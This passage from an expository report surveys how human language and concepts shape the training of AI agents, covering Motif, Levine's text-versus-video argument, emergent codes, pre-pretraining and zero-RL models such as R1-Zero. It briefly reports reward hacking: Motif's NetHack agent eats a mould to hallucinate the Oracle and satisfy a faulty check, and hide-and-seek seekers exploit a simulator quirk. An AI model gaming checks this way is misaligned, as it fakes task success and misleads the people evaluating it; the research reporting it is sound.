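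### Giving concepts to agents

An agent that almost never earns a reward can still learn if it gets a small bonus for finding something new, but its designers have to define "new". In 2022, two groups used language to define it. Mu and colleagues gave a bonus when the written description of a situation was new, and Tam and colleagues compared situations in three-dimensional worlds using networks trained on captioned images. Captions are less sensitive than pixels to unimportant changes, such as a swaying branch, which changes thousands of pixels but seldom changes the caption. Both groups found that agents explored better with these bonuses than with comparable ones that didn't use language.

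Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model to judge whether an event was good as well as new. They chose NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters. On 10% to 20% of its screens, the game displays a message such as "The door opens." The method has four steps:

1. Collect messages from about 10,000 games.
2. Show pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and ask which is better for the player. It can also answer "neither".
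3. Train a network to give each message a score r that fits these preferences. The network assumes that Llama prefers message 1 to message 2 with a probability of e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), so a message that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time.
4. Train an agent by RL with the scores as rewards. Low scores count as zero, and the reward for a message shrinks each time it appears in the same game.

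Llama only evaluates messages. It doesn't receive the map or choose actions, so the agent has to learn for itself how to produce those messages.

An agent trained only on these opinions got a higher game score than one trained on the game score itself. When the task was to reach the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents without Llama's help never succeeded, while Motif made substantial progress. The advantage was smaller when rewards were easier to find. In reaching the second level, Motif learned faster than an agent with an ordinary novelty bonus but ended with a lower success rate. Klissarov and colleagues attribute Motif's success partly to rewards that arrive early. For example, Motif rewards an agent for opening a door, before the agent has found anything useful behind it.

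Performance also improved as the language model grew from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The standard instructions to Llama mentioned a few useful aims, such as killing monsters and collecting gold. Motif still worked without these hints, though less well. Changing the instructions to ask for agents that fight more led to 150% more kills, and asking for gold led to 106% more gold.

The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Motif achieved a success rate of about 30%, which no method had done without human demonstrations, but the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mould and eat it, which makes the character hallucinate, and then to wait near another monster until it looked like the Oracle. The game's check counted this as success. On a version of the task that didn't count hallucinations, Motif still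 did well, but its success rate was lower. With slightly different wording in the instructions to Llama, the agent learned to go down and look for the real Oracle. An agent trained on the task's reward alone didn't discover the trick, so Llama's preferences had made Motif's agent skilful enough to exploit a faulty reward.

Motif also depended on more human and computational work than its learning curves show. NetHack's programmers wrote the messages. The 10,000 games came from ten training runs of a billion steps each, in which agents learned to raise the game score. Llama needed messages from a wide range of situations, and those agents had reached situations that a beginner would never see. Recordings of people playing could have supplied the messages instead, but somebody would have to collect such recordings for an entirely new game.

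Newer agents use language for subgoals as well as rewards. The 2025 tests of Dreamer 4 are the closest match to the four-subgoal calculation. An agent that had seen recordings of people making iron pickaxes almost never made one itself without the ordered list of subgoals, which described what to do next.

Robots can write such lists for themselves. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that when a model called π0 is instructed to clean a kitchen, it can first generate text about picking up the dish and the sponge. A separate part of the network then produces the movements. The company built π0 on Gemma, one of Google's language models, which could already roughly identify objects and locate them in an image. Levine considers this ability to reuse prior knowledge recent AI's main contribution to robotics.

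He also gave an example of how descriptions carry over to new tasks. People use the International Phonetic Alphabet almost only to show how single words sound, but a language model can write a whole recipe in it. The model's training data presumably contained no such recipe, so the model combined what it had learned separately about recipes and the alphabet.

### Levine's case that text copies human thought

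Levine relies on language models for his robots, but he doubts that they learn in the way people do. His essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) tries to explain why text has taught AI systems more than video has. Both kinds of model learn by predicting data, and video contains a great deal about the physical world that is hard to put into words, as Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position: Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*. One would therefore expect video to teach at least as much. Levine's argument runs roughly as follows:

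1. A simple algorithm, next-token prediction, gave language models many of the abilities of a human mind.
2. Scientists usually prefer a simple theory that explains a lot, so it is tempting to conclude that the mind learns by a similar algorithm.
3. If that were right, models that predict video should gain similar abilities by observing the world. So far, they haven't.
4. Text differs from video in that human minds produced it, after they had worked out how to represent the world.
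5. Language models therefore probably gained their abilities by copying the results of human thinking, without the learning process that led to them.

In the essay's words, training a language model is "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". If that is right, existing concepts matter even more than the search arithmetic implies, because they would account for most of what language models can do. The success of language models would also be poor evidence that the same methods could build up such concepts from scratch.

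The third step is the easiest to question. Some of the difference could come from the enormous effort and computation that companies have put into language models. Video models also get better every year, so a failure up to 2025 may not be permanent.

In the interview with Patel, Levine illustrated the difference with the example of a camera pointing out of a window, recording clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model could use all its capacity to predict how ice particles form in the clouds and learn nothing about the pedestrians. Someone who writes about the same scene has already picked out what matters to people.

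The window example and the essay give different but compatible explanations of why text is useful. In the window example, text is useful because it leaves out irrelevant detail, so a video model with a good way to ignore such detail should catch up. The essay implies that text is useful because it records reasoning, such as the steps of a proof or an argument about why a plan failed. Video of the physical world doesn't record reasoning, however well a model filters it.

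Levine thinks that having a purpose would help robots with the first problem. Someone who watches a year of assorted sports and only then learns that they have to play tennis will have wasted most of the year, because they didn't know what to watch for. A robot with a job could get more out of video for the same reason, though Levine doesn't expect this to solve everything.

The platonic representation hypothesis takes its name from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. Quanta Magazine reports its proponents' claim that language models and vision models come to represent things similarly because text and images are both shadows of the same world. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* describes how people who think next-token prediction produces a model of the world cite this similarity as evidence. If they are right, language models have learned about the world and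 not just about human minds. However, people took most of the photographs that vision models learn from, usually of things they had words for, so human interests could have made the two kinds of model alike.

### Testing the argument on video models

If Levine's argument is right, a model trained on video should be worse at learning new abstract tasks than one trained on text. In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) compared CogVideoX1.5-5B, which generates video, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a language model of similar size. They froze both models and trained small LoRA adapters on the same puzzles. The video model received each puzzle grid as an image and generated a short video that ended with the solution, while the language model received the grid as text.

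ARC-AGI is a test in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. With two attempts per grid, the video model solved 16.75% of the tasks and the language model solved 8.00%. The video model also learned most of the other puzzles from fewer examples. In one task, the models had to draw a path between two points. After 100 training examples, the video model connected the points in 87% of tests and the language model in 20.5%. Even with 3,000 examples, the language model reached only 79.5%.

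The language model did better at one of the five board games and puzzles: finding a checkmate in one move. Acuaviva and colleagues suggest that this is because its training text included a lot about chess. That fits the idea that culture passes on the results of past search, since chess players have written about checkmates for centuries, while nobody has written much about random mazes.

These results are evidence against the broad claim that video teaches little that is useful for abstract problems, but they don't refute Levine, for three reasons. First, all the tasks used grids, which favor a model that has learned how shapes move and fit together. Second, both models were small, and two much larger language models had already scored 21% on ARC-AGI in 2024 with a single attempt per grid. Finally, CogVideoX generates video from written descriptions, so it had learned from human language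 too.

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, avoided part of this last problem by training models on text and visual data together, starting from random parameters. According to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), most models that handle both instead join a pretrained language model to a separately pretrained vision network, which makes it hard to tell what either kind of data contributed.

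Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with one trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video. The second model predicted ordinary web text very slightly better and an unfamiliar collection of notes slightly worse, so the video taught it almost nothing that helped with text. By contrast, adding text to a fixed amount of visual data consistently improved the images the model generated. We would expect this asymmetry if Levine's argument is right. But the image tests also favour text, because the model has to draw what a written prompt describes, and a model that understands the prompt better will score higher even if it has learned nothing new about images.

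Video was much more useful for other visual tasks. In a test on questions about images, models trained on 20 billion tokens of practice questions and 80 billion of unlabelled video answered better than models trained on 100 billion tokens of practice questions. Tong and colleagues also trained models to predict what a robot's camera would see after a movement. Training on half navigation data and half general video worked better than training on the same total amount of navigation data alone. In another experiment with 200 billion tokens, raising the share of navigation data above 1% brought almost no improvement. So general video seems to supply a lot of reusable knowledge about how scenes change as a camera moves.

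The same model could also follow instructions in ordinary language. It was trained on movements written as numbers in text, but the researchers could type "get out of the shadow!" and the predicted view would move into the light. Language let them use the simulator for commands it had not been trained on, although they demonstrated this without measuring how often it worked.

As models grew, the amount of visual data they needed also rose faster than the amount of text. Tong and colleagues estimated how to divide a given amount of computation between a larger model and more data. With ten times as much computation, the best amount of text rises about 3.4-fold and the best amount of visual data about 4.3-fold. If a model grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, the ratio of visual data to text it needs rises 14-fold. One possible explanation, as with Levine's window, is that a model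 has to see many scenes before it can separate what matters from the clouds. The experiment doesn't test that explanation. A network design that uses only some of its parameters for each token reduced the gap.

Even these models relied on human concepts to learn vision. Their default visual input came from SigLIP 2, a network already trained to match images to written descriptions, so language had shaped that input before their own training began. When Tong and colleagues used raw pixels instead, the quality of generated images fell clearly, while answers to questions about images suffered less. This supports the simpler of Levine's explanations. Much of the difficulty with video lies in picking out what matters, and human descriptions are one way to do that.

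### When human concepts mislead

Dubey and colleagues also built a game in which human knowledge was a handicap. It showed a robot, a princess and empty space with hidden rewards. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal, went straight to her and ended the game. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward. A false concept can also be worse than none. In the main experiment, misleading pictures slowed players down more than plain blocks did (6.1 minutes compared with 4.3).

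A concept that helps at the start can also limit an agent later. Motif's agents learn from a weighted sum of two rewards,

r_total = α₁ × r_language + α₂ × r_task

If α₁ stays large, an agent may lose reward by using a better strategy that Llama rates poorly. Designers could reduce α₁ during training, so that human concepts guide the early search but not the final result. They would have to decide when to reduce it, and the StarCraft example suggests that they may need to wait a long time, because AlphaStar's agents still benefited from staying close to human play after billions of steps.

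### What text leaves out

Text is a poor guide to physical skill because writers have little reason to explain what every reader can already do. A recipe, for example, tells the cook to fold in the egg whites but not how to move each finger. In the interview, Levine cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are hard for AI, while tasks people find difficult, such as chess and calculus, are often easier.

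π0 needs its own module for movement because words can't represent motor commands well. The commands are continuous and change many times a second. Physical Intelligence has to collect recordings of robots to train the module, and Levine estimated that the company had 10 to 100 times less data than people use to train models on images and text. He doesn't know how much would be enough. The result with 1% navigation data suggests that general pretraining might reduce the amount needed, but predicting the view from a wheeled robot is much easier than folding a shirt.

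Some physical skills seem to combine without words. One of the company's robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts, started folding one, and put the other back in the bin when it got in the way. Nobody had deliberately taught it to do that. If skills learned by practice can combine as words do, language is not the only source of reusable abstractions.

### Who paid for the concepts

A sceptic can accept every saving described so far and still deny that human concepts reduce the total work of learning. People did the searching earlier, and developers then used a great deal of computation to extract the results from text. Even the players in Dubey's experiments may get their interest in objects from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If all of this counts, existing concepts shift the work of learning to somebody else.

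This is a good objection to comparisons that treat a pretrained agent as if it started from nothing, but it matters less to someone deciding how to build an agent today. People have already invented language and arithmetic, so builders don't have to repeat that work. Pretraining does cost money, but that cost can be spread over many skills, as it is when Voyager uses GPT-4.

Human data helps an agent less when people have no useful concepts to pass on. A new scientific instrument may produce signals that nobody has named, and a new material may behave in ways that no textbook describes. An agent can still use general ideas such as cause, measurement and comparison, but someone has to develop the missing concepts, and it may have to be the agent.

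## Whether agents can form their own language and concepts

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. One participant in the debate about training environments gave it as an example of a world without ready-made abstractions. It contains no doors, tools or words, so agents in it would have to develop their own abstractions. A large enough grid can run any computer program, so an intelligent agent could in principle exist inside one, but nobody knows how to get an agent to develop there.

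A high score in training doesn't show that agents have formed their own concepts, because an agent can memorise a separate response to each situation. Suppose an agent has practised moving red cubes and blue balls. If it has a useful concept of red, it should be able to apply that concept to other tasks, such as finding or sorting red things. It should also be able to combine concepts, and so handle a blue cube the first time it sees one. Its concepts should also help it learn faster in an unfamiliar world than an untrained agent would.

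### Codes that agents invent

Researchers study invented languages with the signalling game. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) describes a simple version with two neural networks. The sender sees an object, such as a red cube, and sends the receiver a short sequence of numbers. The receiver tries to pick out the red cube from several candidates. The numbers mean nothing at first, so the receiver can only guess. When it guesses correctly, training makes both agents more likely to repeat what they did, and they gradually develop a shared code.

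If objects have five properties with ten possible values each, there are 100,000 different objects. The agents could learn an arbitrary message for each one. Or they could use one symbol for each value, which takes only 50 symbols and lets the receiver understand descriptions of objects it has never seen. A code like this, in which the parts of a message have their own meanings, is compositional. Researchers often measure this with topographic similarity, the correlation between

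d(x, y) and d(mₓ, mᵧ)

over many pairs of objects x and y. The first distance is how much the objects differ and the second is how much their messages differ. A high score means that similar objects get similar messages.

Trained networks can usually communicate well enough to win the game, but according to *From Signals to Structure* (2026), their codes are often not compositional. Compositional codes appear more reliably when the objects have a clear structure, when new learners keep replacing old ones, or when training favours codes that are easy to teach. Replacing old learners with new ones also made invented words more regular in Kirby's experiment with people.

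Agents have little reason to communicate more than the game requires. Choosing between two pictures takes only one bit of information, which the sender can supply by indicating which picture is brighter. Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni found in 2018 that agents trained on photographs could also play successfully with images of random noise. This suggests that their symbols described low-level patterns rather than the objects in the photographs.

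In experiments by Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues in 2020, agents that had seen enough different objects could describe new combinations even when their codes scored poorly on compositionality. The main benefit of a compositional code was that new agents learned it more easily. Chaabouni and others at DeepMind later extended the game to large collections of photographs and populations of agents, but the agents still only had to identify a picture, not make plans, ask questions or discuss anything absent.

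The receiver's design matters too. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) points out that receivers in traditional models learn a response to each whole message, so they can't use the meanings of its parts, whereas more capable receivers can. *Math Takes Two* (2026) sets a harder test, in which agents must invent symbols for quantities and then extend them to new quantities. Passing it would be much better evidence of a concept of number than winning a signalling game.

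Some recent work replaces these small networks with language models whose parameters don't change, as in *From Signals to Structure* and *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026). These experiments can show how agents settle on new conventions, but not whether agents could invent a language from scratch, because the models already know human languages.

### Pressure from opponents, tasks and earlier generations

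Agents can also develop useful concepts without talking, if they keep facing new problems in their environment. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek study, a team of hiders played against a team of seekers in a simulated area with movable boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' rewards were the reverse. The agents received no reward for using objects.

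The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could reach them. After about 380 million games, the seekers found they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulator let agents move while holding the box beneath them. By about 460 million games, or roughly 110 billion steps at 240 steps per game, the hiders had learned to lock all the boxes first.

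OpenAI then tested whether the agents had learned anything more general about objects. It trained them further on five new tasks in the same simulated physics, such as remembering where objects were and arranging boxes to match a plan. They did slightly better than agents trained from scratch on three tasks and no better on the other two. OpenAI suggested that their knowledge of objects was tied to the particular strategies of hide-and-seek. Competition had forced the agents to keep inventing strategies, but the strategies did not break down into parts that the agents could easily reuse.

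DeepMind's XLand, introduced in 2021, varies the tasks as well as the opponents. It generates landscapes and builds goals from simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere or keeping an opponent in view. Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, totaling 200 billion steps. These agents could make some progress on almost every new task that was possible, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When they had no ready solution, they often moved objects around until something worked.

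In 2023, DeepMind's adaptive agent, AdA, learned to experiment more systematically. Its tasks had hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. AdA got several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones, although its parameters stayed fixed. It often used the first attempts to discover the rules and the later ones to exploit them. It adapted to new tasks within minutes, about as quickly as people did, but only after a lot of training on tasks from a pool of up to 25 billion.

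XLand's agents pass the first two tests for useful concepts within their own world, since they can reuse what they know and apply it to new combinations of goals and rules. DeepMind did not show that they could apply it in a world with different physics or different kinds of objects. People also chose the relations that made up every goal, such as "near", "holding" and "in view", so agents that practised with them in millions of tasks had considerable help in forming those concepts.

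An agent could also build on what earlier agents found out. Jonathan Cook and colleagues simulated this cultural accumulation in 2024. Each new agent learned by trial and error while watching a trained one, which was present less and less often. The next agent then watched the newly trained one. Successive generations did better than a single agent with as much experience as all of them combined. One likely reason is that a long-lived learner gets stuck in early habits, while a newcomer can copy what works and still explore. The improvement depended on copying the right amount, since an agent that copied too much never improved on its teacher and one that copied too little lost what its teacher knew.

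The tasks in that study were small, such as remembering a sequence or visiting places in the right order. The agents passed on only behaviour that others could watch, so an idea with no visible effect would have been lost. People avoid this loss partly through language, which these agents lacked.

### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so researchers can check whether it arrived at the same concepts as people. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in its network. As the network evaluates a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, z. For a concept such as king safety, the researchers looked for weights w and a constant b that made

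w · z + b

match a conventional chess program's score for that concept. If the same weights also work on new positions, the layer contains information about king safety in an easily readable form.

Researchers found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network this way, including the value of the pieces, threats and how freely the pieces can move. The network contained much more of this information after training than before. But the method can't show that AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves, and it can find only concepts that somebody has already named and measured.

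Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find the unnamed ones in 2023. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line from the same position, and looked for a direction v in the network's numbers such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ comes from the better line and z⁻ from the worse one. A direction that separates good lines from bad ones in many positions may represent a strategic idea. The researchers kept those that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

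Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. The study had only four players, and some of the gain could be due to practice, but the result suggests that people can learn ideas from an agent that wasn't trained on human games.

This is encouraging for understanding agents trained without human data, but chess is an unusually easy case. AlphaZero and the grandmasters have the same board, moves and goal, and people have spent centuries naming the patterns that arise in play. An agent trained in an unfamiliar world might have concepts for which nobody has a measure or even a good example. Schut and colleagues also discarded any concepts that the weaker network couldn't learn, so their study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans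 can't learn.

### Pretraining on sequences that nobody wrote

Language models learn facts about the world from text, but they may also learn general skills, such as keeping track of something mentioned much earlier. If so, they should be able to learn those skills from sequences generated by a simple program, without any human data. Researchers test this by training a model briefly on such sequences, a stage they call pre-pretraining, before training it on ordinary text.

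In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of brackets before training them on text. Every opening bracket has to close eventually, but pairs can cross, as in ([)]. To predict such a string, a model has to remember which brackets are still open. Random strings and strings that repeated themselves, such as 123123, made later learning of text worse. Strings that copied the brackets' short-range statistics but not the rule worked less well than the bracket strings. The benefit of the bracket strings therefore depended on their structure, not just on extra training.

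Other groups have tried different programs. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used simple operations on lists, such as sorting and removing duplicates. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used sequences from grids like the Game of Life, each with its own randomly chosen rule, which the model has to infer from earlier frames. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) used generated logical derivations. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

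| Study | Generated data | Model size | Reported saving in training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | About 30 million tokens of brackets | 1 billion | 33% of 1.6 billion |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2 million tokens of list operations | Small | 45% of 655 million |
| Lee and colleagues | 164 million tokens from grids | 3 billion | Up to about 38% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2.5 billion tokens of logic | 254 million | 36 billion, to reach 80% on a set of language tasks |
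| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Brackets, for about 1% of the compute | 3 billion | At least 21 billion, to match a benchmark average |

The first three rows compare how well the models predict text, and the last two compare test scores. The difference matters in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, where logic and brackets each reduced the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only about 1%. The large saving comes from 17 tasks, and Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one pre-pretrained model reached 80%. This favours pre-pretraining because it excludes any task that only the ordinary model mastered.

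Researchers also disagree about what the models learn. Hu and colleagues thought that brackets taught something like grammar, which is also nested. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent improvement in grammar, but in all 12 combinations of model size and training text, their models got better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text. They conclude that useful sequences teach a model to find a particular earlier item. Removing duplicates only requires the model to know whether an item has appeared, and this task lowered their benchmark scores by 7.2 points. But it was one of the most useful tasks for Jiang and colleagues, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

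The most serious challenge to Lee and colleagues' results comes from *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026). They first reproduced one of those results, a 5.4% reduction in perplexity from pre-pretraining on grids. They then started the models with and without pre-pretraining from smaller random values in the part of the network that represents tokens. This change alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the advantage of the grids disappeared. Much of the reported saving may therefore have come from correcting poor starting values.

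Stern and colleagues also compared the two methods using the same total computation. Generated sequences never improved text prediction more than ordinary text did, even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and the ordinary model had to train on them repeatedly. Pre-pretraining did help when added to a fixed 50 or 100 million tokens of text, roughly what a person might learn from, but not when added to a billion.

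These results don't fully settle the matter, because Yamaguchi and colleagues used larger models and found gains in test scores, which can improve without much change in text prediction. But they didn't vary the starting values, most of their comparisons rest on a single run, and the average gain at 7 billion parameters was only 0.6 points. Repeating the 3-billion-parameter experiment with well-chosen starting values would show whether the saving of 21 billion tokens is real. For now, there is reasonable evidence that programs can supply some of the general structure in text, but it is doubtful that this saves much when text is plentiful.

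### Training without any text

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, went further and never trained their models on text at all. One network, the generator, writes short computer programs. A second, the learner, tries to predict their output. Both start from random parameters. The generator can't simply earn reward for output that is hard to predict, because it would then learn to produce random noise. Its reward for a program is instead

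r = |g · PΔ|

Here g is the change to the learner's parameters that would most quickly increase its error on the program's output, Δ is the difference between its current parameters and those it had halfway through its training so far, and P adjusts the scale of each parameter. The reward is large when training on the output would move the parameters further in the direction they have already been moving. Noise earns little reward because it pushes the parameters in no consistent direction.

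Within 512 rounds, the generator had written a program that outputs the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Generating programs at random would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to produce one. The learner also became steadily better at predicting text, images, music and speech it had never trained on. It could work out some new tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples with nearly perfect accuracy. Learning from random programs improved its predictions much more slowly, so a large supply of computation wasn't enough without a way to choose what was worth learning.

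This is one of the clearest cases of agents developing reusable patterns without human data, but the models were tiny, with fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so human data had some indirect influence. The learner also picked up more about text and code from sequences generated by hand-designed grammars.

Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by dividing what data teaches into two parts. They propose that a model's prediction error is roughly

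L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/D_cᵝ + C/D_uᵞ

where N is the size of the model, D_c is how much it has learned about its particular world and D_u is how much universal structure it has learned. E is the error that remains however large these become, and the other letters are constants. Computation can increase D_u without limit but can't increase D_c. A program can teach a model to recognise that a pattern repeats, but no amount of computation will reveal that Paris is the capital of France. The formula fits the trends they measured, though they haven't tested the two kinds of learning separately.

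### A child raised in a simulation

A child learns its first language from people who already speak one, and some think an agent could do the same. In a method one writer called obvious, developers would put a sufficiently capable agent in a simulated home where adults talk to it and to each other, and let it act, play and reply. The writer guessed that this might take ten years of data, perhaps from a thousand volunteers giving a couple of weeks each, and suspected that nobody had bothered to try.

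The labour would be affordable. A thousand people working 80 hours each would provide 80,000 hours of company. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day is awake for about 44,000 hours in ten years. At $20 an hour, the volunteers' time would be worth $1.6 million. The simulation couldn't run faster than people can talk, but a thousand copies of the agent could learn at once and share what they learned. It is less certain that the agent could learn as efficiently as a child.

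The adults supply human data whenever they speak, point at something or correct a mistake, so the experiment would not show that an agent can form its own language. It could still show how little human data an agent needs. If the child heard 100 million words, that would be about 1/100,000 of the 10 trillion tokens a large language model might train on.

Developers could replace the volunteers with language models, which would be faster and cheaper, but the agent would still learn indirectly from human text. To remove human data altogether, developers would need the adults to be agents that had developed their own language. That language would have to be rich enough to be worth teaching, but the codes that agents have invented so far mostly serve to pick one object out of a set.

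## Training on human data first and in environments afterwards

Most leading agents of 2026 learned from human text first, so they already have a language when they begin to practise, unlike agents that have to invent their own codes. Practice also takes much less compute in this order, because more of the agent's attempts succeed.

### How a language model becomes an agent

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. After a bug report, it might write a fix, but it might also write another bug report, since both follow bug reports on the web. Developers usually turn a base model into an agent as follows:

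1. They may train it on some demonstrations, so that it writes commands in a format that a computer can run.
2. They put it in a sandbox with a task, such as a program that fails a test.
3. The model writes a command. The sandbox runs it and adds the output to the text that the model reads before writing its next command. This continues until the model submits its work or runs out of tokens.
4. A checking program scores the result, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't.
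5. The model makes several attempts at the same task. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely.
6. The updated model tries the next batch of tasks.

Researchers call the procedure "zero RL" when they skip the first step. The "zero" means that the model sees no demonstrations between pretraining and RL, though it may still have seen human data during pretraining.

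A common method for the fifth step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its weight in training is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its weight is +3.87, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from the tasks it most needs to learn.

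### A million attempts or five

A model with a pass rate of p needs 1/p attempts on average per success. The table compares two models that use 10,000 tokens per attempt, at Erdil and colleagues' assumed price of $15 per million tokens.

| | Passes 1 time in 1,000,000 | Passes 1 time in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per success | 1,000,000 | 5 |
| Tokens per success | 10 billion | 50,000 |
| Cost per success | $150,000 | $0.75 |
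| Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts | 0.0016% | 97% |

RL needs thousands or millions of successes, so a model that starts with random parameters would need too much compute to learn this way. It would succeed less than once in a million attempts. For example, if a task requires one particular ten-token command, and the model picks each token at random from 100,000, it will write that command once in 10⁵⁰ attempts on average.

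Pretraining raises the pass rate on thousands of kinds of task at once, because people have written many commands, proofs and bug fixes, and a model that predicts such text often writes something close to what a task needs.

### R1-Zero and Absolute Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example of zero RL. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Fixed rules checked whether the answer was correct and whether the model had separated its reasoning from its answer, but no rule or person judged the reasoning itself.

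On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for secondary school pupils, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. The score reached 86.7% when the model answered each question several times and gave its most common answer. The model also learned to write longer solutions and to check them. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

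DeepSeek deliberately skipped demonstrations for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explored. But the RL stage relied heavily on pretraining. DeepSeek says that the web pages used for pretraining contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from those. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), by another team, reports that a different base model already showed some reflection and checking before any RL, and that training then strengthened these behaviors.

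The RL stage also used far less compute than pretraining. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, FLOP. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, RL took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.5% as much. Its share of the hardware time was probably higher, because generating text uses hardware less efficiently than pretraining does. DeepSeek puts the RL stage at 101,000 GPU hours, which would cost about $202,000 to rent.

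R1-Zero was hard to use, partly because it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. To make the finished product, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. An early version followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored lower on AIME, at 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. More RL and more examples then raised the score to 79.8%. In this case, human-style demonstrations mostly made the model easier to use and added little to its final skill at mathematics.

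Absolute Zero removes another human contribution, the questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both invent programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the output, with one of the three missing:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Given examples of inputs and outputs, write the program.

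A computer runs the code, so it can check every answer. The model earns 1 for solving a puzzle. For inventing one, it earns

1 − s

where s is the share of attempts that solve the puzzle, but it earns nothing if s is 0 or 1. A puzzle that the model solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75, while an impossible one earns nothing. This keeps the puzzles hard but solvable as the model improves, much as an evenly matched opponent does in self-play.

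Two models with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics after training only on code. Across mathematics and coding, the method beat earlier zero-RL models by 1.8 points, although those models had trained on tens of thousands of questions chosen by people.

The paper's subtitle describes self-play "with zero data", but the method starts from a pretrained model. A model with random parameters could not write a valid program. Larger base models also gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. This pattern would be expected if RL were drawing on what the models had learned in pretraining. Both R1-Zero and Absolute Zero therefore belong on the fourth level of the scale of human data, whereas Cowsik and colleagues' models came much closer to using no human data.

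### Whether practice adds abilities

If RL works by selecting among things a model can already do, it may never teach the model anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with pass rate p, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RL on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts.

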